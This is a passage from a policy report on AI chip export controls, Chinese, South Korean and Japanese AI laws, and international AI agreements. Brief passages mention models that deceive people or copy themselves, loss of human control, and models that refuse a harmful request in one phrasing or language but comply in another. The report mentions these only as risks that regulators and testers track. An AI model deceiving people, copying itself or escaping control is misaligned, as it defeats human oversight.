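The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, needed a measure that would identify AI chips without naming every product. It chose total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an H20 about 148 trillion:

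H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The threshold is 4,800. The H100 is more than three times over it, and the H20 reaches only half.

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. To keep selling to China, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of their processing power. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a limit based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by using several smaller chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also blacklisted 13 entities, made up of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries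 then needed a licence to send them finished chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Under that rule, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 could still need a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density (TPP divided by chip area) was at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It is 32 points below the TPP threshold in the first test and 0.3 points below the density threshold in the second.

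TPP leaves out memory speed, which often limits how quickly a model can generate text. A chip that is poor for training can therefore be very good for running a finished model. The H20 is an example, with faster memory than the H100.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the risk-data company Kharon, the rule would have sorted the world into three tiers, each with different licensing rules for high-end chips.

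The rule also would have required companies to get permission before sending the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to a broad set of countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, though some companies would have qualified for an exemption. Published weights were outside the rule. This requirement would have affected American developers directly, for instance when they wanted to run a model in a foreign data centre, but they could still have trained and released models at home without permission.

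The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published advice the same day on preventing the diversion of chips. American industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another 18 months to formally repeal the text, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that, as a possible result, Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance issued on May 31, BIS (2026) stated that exporters needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated. BIS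 said this requirement dated from 2023, so such sales without a licence would already have been illegal.

### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales of a chip built to comply with the rules. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

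In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It now considers them case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's published specifications show where these limits fall:

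| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, which the same administration had considered too risky nine months earlier. Blackwell chips exceed both limits, so the Bureau of Industry and Security still applies a presumption of denial to export license applications for them.

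The applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay orders from American customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

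Under the first condition, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 H200s to China if it had delivered a million to American customers. That would be a large addition for a country short of advanced chips. The conditions protect American supply and military security, but none of them covers how Chinese developers test their models.

Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were modest. The company sold $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, there in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace".

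### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries.

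"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the limit in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation, a developer that rented all 758 chips would need nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. Newer chips wouldn't shorten it, because the limit applies to the chips' combined performance. The rule therefore allows research and the training of small models but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence.

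BIS applied the licence requirement to the chips themselves, which are clearly exportable goods. It thereby avoided the question of whether remote use counts as an export, which arose with Anthropic's models. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator may need a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing data centres contestable.

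Data centres that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American developer can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

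In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing the rule. That is unusual for an export rule, and it came when members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

The early commercial effect seems large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them overseas.

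### What Congress might add

Every change so far has come from the executive branch, which could reverse any of them. The Senate's annual defence bill would make some of the limits harder to undo. In July 2026 its manager's amendment, a package of changes negotiated before the floor debate, included three chip bills, according to Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*:

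- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in decisions on chip exports to countries such as China. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to them for 18 months, cut from two years in an earlier version (Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026)).
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms that help detect smuggled chips.
- The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

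The AI OVERWATCH Act would also write the H200 rule's technical limits into law, so a later administration could not raise them by publishing a new rule, the way BIS did in January.

The House version of the defence bill has none of these provisions, so their passage depends on negotiations between the two chambers. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Much of the technology industry opposes them. An earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

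### How many chips get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, which had intensified the debate over whether the United States does enough to keep its chips out of China.

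All figures for AI chip smuggling are estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis now has a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run roughly 1.1 million of them. On Epoch AI's estimates, that would be more computing power than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 but less than OpenAI. The conversion is rough because newer chips use more power but do more work per watt.

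If the true total is at least half the SemiAnalysis figure, far more chips have entered China illegally than Nvidia sold there under licence in its third quarter. But many companies would share the smuggled chips, and a developer that depends on smugglers can't easily plan a cluster of 100,000 identical chips or get them repaired.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it will require smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). This could catch customers who hide behind an intermediary, but it relies on cloud companies to investigate the people who pay them.

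### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter limits, cites Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba. Lin told a Beijing conference that the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10- to 100-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a five-fold difference. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reason to hide theirs.

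The controls didn't cause all of this gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. But Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and bought them from smugglers, which suggests that they would have bought many more if they could.

China's own production hadn't filled the gap by 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each chip had matched an H100, together they would have provided about an eighth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of the year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low estimate, because it implied that the controls were working. Chinese output has probably grown since.

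The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, Chinese models took about seven months on average to match the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. By the earlier estimates of training efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability falls ten-fold every seven months to two years. A ten-fold shortage of compute could therefore explain a delay of seven months to two years by itself. The average lag is at the bottom of that range, so Chinese developers have probably made up for some of the shortage through more efficient methods, published research and distillation from American models.

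Developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train their best models, and a lag in test scores doesn't reflect all of these uses. A country could be seven months behind on benchmarks and much further behind in how many AI agents it can run at once.

Opponents argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, thinks they may give Huawei, Cambricon and others an advantage that subsidies never could, and weaken Nvidia's position in the market. A Chinese company that can't count on Nvidia has to order domestic chips and adapt its software to them, and it may not switch back later. The US government's reversals strengthen this argument. It banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, so a Chinese buyer would have been unwise to plan a data centre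 around any American chip.

But China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 even when the US government permitted them. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would probably have slowed that effort without stopping it. Huawei's main difficulty is making enough advanced chips, and extra orders don't solve that if its suppliers can't buy the best manufacturing equipment. The equipment controls that the MATCH Act would extend may therefore affect China's self-reliance more than the rules on selling it Nvidia's H200.

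## National laws in China, South Korea and Japan

Chinese developers need government approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Officials test the service first and can delay its release until its answers satisfy them. No law in force in the United States or the EU gives regulators that power over every new public chatbot. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 and Japan passed one in May 2025, but both are much less restrictive than China's rules.

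### Approval for a public chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Their main requirement, in Article 17, is that any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The quoted phrase comes from older rules for online platforms and in practice covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the requirement.

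On paper this looks like a formality. Under the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 refers to, a company files within ten working days of starting its service. But Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and described a second, much harder procedure for public generative AI:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm registration, which is fairly easy.
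2. It assesses its own model and submits the results, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling data.
3. It creates test accounts so that provincial officials, or agencies working for them, can try the model before launch.
4. If the officials object, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The CAC accepts the filing, and the service can go online.

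Scholars have disagreed about whether this filing process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now merely register. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. Nobody outside the government knows how often officials have turned a service away, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and companies can keep resubmitting, although a company that does so for months has in effect been refused.

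By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 services by October 31, 2026. Of these, 133 completed it in September and October. That rate of more than two a day suggests that officials can't examine most of them closely. Another 955 apps and features, which use a model that has already completed the process, have gone through a lighter registration with local offices.

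Few of these services are likely to involve frontier models. Beijing alone accounts for 259 filings, and Science and Technology Daily reports that these include industry-specific models and small models that run on phones.

### The test questions

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out what companies should test. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so companies have good reason to follow it.

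The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under violations of "socialist core values", a heading that covers inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The main pass marks are these:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
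|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

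The first test sets a single pass mark for all the risks together. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions on one of these risks, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed everything else. That may be tolerable for embarrassing answers, but it would be a poor way to test for help with biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough to enable harm.

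In China, companies test their own models against the generative AI content security standard. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise noted that the 2024 draft required no red-teaming, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question if a user rephrased it. But provincial officials often ask for more than the standard does. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommended testing with 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Officials also run their own tests.

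The standard draws on a technical document from February 2024, which also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The draft standard left out that passage, and the 31 risks in the final version include none of these abilities.

### Labels, companions and agents

Most of China's later rules also deal with what reaches the public. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Beijing's officials enforce both requirements. In a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they took down 57 apps and 2,337 accounts, according to Science and Technology Daily.

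Since July 15, 2026, further rules have covered AI companions that offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and must remind users that they are talking to an AI (Hong Kong China News Agency).

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no specific duty and sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The law's higher fines may matter more in practice, because the Interim Measures refer to it for penalties. The maximum fine for the most serious security failures is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

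China has also begun to regulate agents. Three government departments issued policy guidance in 2026 that names 19 typical uses, and seven national standards cover how agents connect to one another, according to Xinhua. On November 6 the industry ministry announced stricter checks on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. The checks include risk assessments and changes to the tests that devices must pass before connecting to telecoms networks, Xinhua reports. Manufacturers must also get an expert assessment before sending an upgraded agent to devices already in use. Officials could use these checks to keep an unsafe product off the market, but they apply to devices and the agents on them, not to the training of the underlying model.

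China has had guidance on catastrophic risk since 2024, when it published a safety framework that addresses loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a fuller version from 2025, and The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports another update in September 2026. None of these versions is binding. The authorities are also building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) connects the benchmark to concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

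Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and political content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Consistent with this, none of the binding rules seems to let an official stop a training run because a model has become too capable.

### Training, internal use and open weights

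The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have covered all generative AI services. The final version covers only services for the public in China and exempts research and internal use, as Tech Jack Solutions notes. A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size and let its staff use it without filing anything under these rules.

The standard also covers training. For example, a company should discard a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and should check its models for backdoors. But a company that never offers a public service doesn't have to show officials that it took these steps.

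Open-weight releases are a bigger gap. The Measures regulate services, so publishing weights does not by itself appear to require a filing, though a company that uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China must file. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems whose weights anyone can download.

Some of the work done for a filing carries over to the published model. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so the developer has to train some safeguards into the weights. But the keyword filters and the staff who monitor conversations cover only the hosted service, and users can remove the trained safeguards by fine-tuning the model further.

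Chinese developers argue that open weights let security teams inspect and adapt a model for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This benefit is real, but models still need to be tested for dangerous abilities before their weights are released, and no Chinese rule seems to require such a test.

### What Chinese companies have promised

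In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the commitments strikingly similar to those made by developers elsewhere. China's AI Industry Alliance coordinates them, according to China Daily. The alliance has also led separate commitments on agent safety, which 13 companies signed (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

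According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the companies restated their general commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The Chinese signatories at Seoul had not kept their promises either. The main exception to this weak record is the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, on a framework for managing frontier risks, and published test results with it.

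Concordia AI's independent evaluation report on frontier models for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The improvement in misuse safeguards is encouraging because the filing system puts little direct pressure on companies to prevent catastrophic misuse.

Asia Society reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people at a conference said American chip controls left companies with too little computing power for safety tests. This may explain some missing evaluations, but writing and publishing a safety framework takes almost no computing power.

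### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry or regulates "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. It also imposes safety duties on the most powerful systems, with a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's.

A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. As written, this goes further than China's Measures because it covers risks other than harmful content and applies before launch.

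A system that meets the compute threshold falls under these duties only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of serious, widespread effects on people's safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met all the conditions. Outside estimates already put at least one model, xAI's Grok 4, well above 10²⁶ operations, so the other conditions seem to have excluded it. The ministry doesn't appear to have publicly named a covered model since.

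If a company breaks the safety duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised this approach as a model for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*), though it has an obvious interest in light enforcement. Critics say the Act remains unclear. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said companies could not tell who had which duties, and that the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims were inadequate when an AI system itself takes a harmful action (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서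 혼선*).

An amendment that took effect on July 21 addressed neither problem. Edaily reports that it requires public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases and supports people who have difficulty using AI.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's May 2025 AI law calls for businesses to cooperate with government AI policy and lets officials investigate problems and give guidance. The guidance is not binding, and the law has no penalties. Officials can still publicly embarrass a company, which may work better on firms that depend on Japanese customers than on a foreign developer with most of its business elsewhere.

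Japan's government has decided that its AI law is too weak. On November 11, 2026, a working group proposed imposing safety duties on companies with sufficiently capable AI and letting the state demand reports and issue binding orders (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026)). A fuller outline a week later covered models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It included foreign companies and limited penalties to companies that disobey an order or fail to report, according to 日本時事新聞.

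On November 27, a government AI panel outlined a bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Companies would have to report major incidents, which Kyodo links to fears of losing control of AI. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proposed maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

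The fine would be lower than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The orders and inspections would change more than the fine would, because Japanese officials could then require a safety measure instead of recommending it.

### What an official can refuse

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials hold back a public launch? | Yes, by not accepting the filing | No general approval step | No |
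| Can they act after a launch? | Yes, including by suspending a service | They can order a company to stop or correct a violation | They can only investigate and advise; the planned bill would add orders |
| Can they refuse a training run? | No specific power | No approval step; safety duties for covered models | No |
| Do the binding rules address catastrophic risk? | Barely | Yes, for covered models | Not yet |
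| Have officials used the power? | Yes, mostly over content | No public order against a frontier model | They have no power to refuse |

China has the strongest power to block a launch, but its officials use it mainly to control what chatbots say. They could extend it to frontier risks without building a new system, by adding tests for hacking or weapons to the access they already get to public models before launch. An official with a list of questions can check whether a chatbot avoids a banned subject, but measuring hacking ability takes specialists and simulated networks like AISI's. Even with those, a test tied to public services would miss models that a company uses only internally, and might miss model weights that it publishes without running a chatbot.

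## Agreements between governments

Since 2023 governments have signed several declarations on AI, negotiated a treaty and set up scientific bodies, but no agreement in force obliges a state to limit frontier training or to let anyone inspect it. Chinese officials can block a chatbot's release in China, and the European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but only American authorities could stop a company in California from training one. Other countries can hold the United States to a limit on training only if it has agreed to one.

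### What each kind of agreement can require

A declaration is a political statement. Governments negotiate and endorse the wording but accept no legal duty, so a later government can ignore the declaration without breaking international law.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and only once it has entered into force. Signing comes earlier and mainly signals an intention to ratify. Treaties usually place duties on states rather than companies, so if one capped training compute, each country would still have to pass a law applying the cap to its own developers. The treaty would also need some form of inspection, because a country that respected the cap would want to know that its rivals did too.

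A technical network connects government agencies that do similar work. Its members can develop a common test for dangerous abilities, but none of them has to use the test or act on the result.

### Four summits

The best-known declarations come from a series of AI summits:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it offered on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Recognition of the danger and joint research |
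| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Safety as one aim among many |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access and development |

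At Bletchley, the United States and China accepted in writing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they expected to differ by country.

At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Companies promised at the same summit to set such thresholds for themselves. Thresholds agreed between governments could have become the basis for an international limit, but governments adopted none at the Paris summit nine months later.

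The Paris statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. The US and the UK both refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. The UK government objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

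The names of the summits changed too, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in New Delhi. This was partly because the US changed presidents and partly because more countries took part. Most participating countries have no frontier developer, so they can do little about how anyone trains a model and have more to gain from affordable computing power and trained workers. The US and UK both endorsed the New Delhi text, which was easier to accept because it committed them to so little.

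Governments turned their attention back to AI safety in the autumn of 2026, after incidents with AI agents that summer. On November 9 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration from a meeting of policymakers, researchers and developers. The participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They also called for quick results on incident reporting and verification. Verification would be very important for any future limit on training, but the declaration can't oblige a government to open a data centre to inspectors.

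### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to negotiate the treaty.

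States that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights and democratic processes. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, require risk assessments, and have an independent body oversee compliance. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. They report to a conference of the member states, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot impose fines.

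The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. This flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but it also lets two members treat the same private developer very differently.

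States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence, so a military laboratory could train a frontier model without being subject to it.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which would cover most frontier training. The exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents break into other people's systems might therefore lose the exemption. A state would then have to address the risks of that test, but the convention would not require it to limit how large or capable the next model could be.

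The convention's first signatories, in September 2024, included the United States, the UK, Israel and the EU, Irish Tech News reported. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Far fewer have ratified it. The EU did so on May 15, 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database gives no entry-into-force date, so the convention does not appear to be in force yet.

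The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. Once both requirements are met, a three-month wait begins, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after the wait ends. For example, if they were met on December 10, 2026, the wait would end on March 10, 2027, and the convention would take effect on April 1.

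The convention would matter most for frontier development if the United States ratified it, but the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting to. China hasn't signed.

### Scientific reports and shared tests

Governments have agreed more readily on who should study AI than on what to do about it. Those at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report gives officials in many countries a common summary of the evidence but makes no policy recommendations.

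The United Nations has created a similar body with a broader membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They produce an annual report that governments can use to make policy, but it does not prescribe any. The panel does not cover military AI. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against them.

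The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Countries without frontier developers can speak at the dialogue, unlike at the G7, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

The UN Security Council could in principle do much more, because it can impose duties on every member state. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could limit frontier training only if both accepted the limit. The Council held a meeting on AI on September 23, 2026, which the Élysée text lists among recent efforts at cooperation. It doesn't seem to have adopted any such limit.

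Government testing institutes have had their own network since November 2024. It began with ten members, including the American and British institutes but no Chinese one. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name, too, has since dropped the word "safety". Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

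The network's members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply in another language, or a small change in how testers set up an agent may change its score. This work would help if countries later wanted to enforce a common limit, because they would first have to agree on how to measure what they were limiting. But the network doesn't give its members the right to test models.

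### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from June 15 to 17, 2026, days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The other leaders had just seen that Washington could cut off their access to the best models without consulting them. Zach Meyers of CERRE said the episode showed that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it showed a need to "build out and diversify".

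Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were due to join the G7 leaders for a working lunch, along with the heads of smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. In a joint statement, the leaders promised to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), which notes that the G7 has no formal powers. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* explains that allies could use the models to strengthen their defences against hacking by rivals such as China.

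The talks at Evian were therefore at least as much about access as about control. A trusted-partner scheme would let the United States decide who counted as trusted. No public agreement seems to give the other members a right to access or a say in what American companies train.

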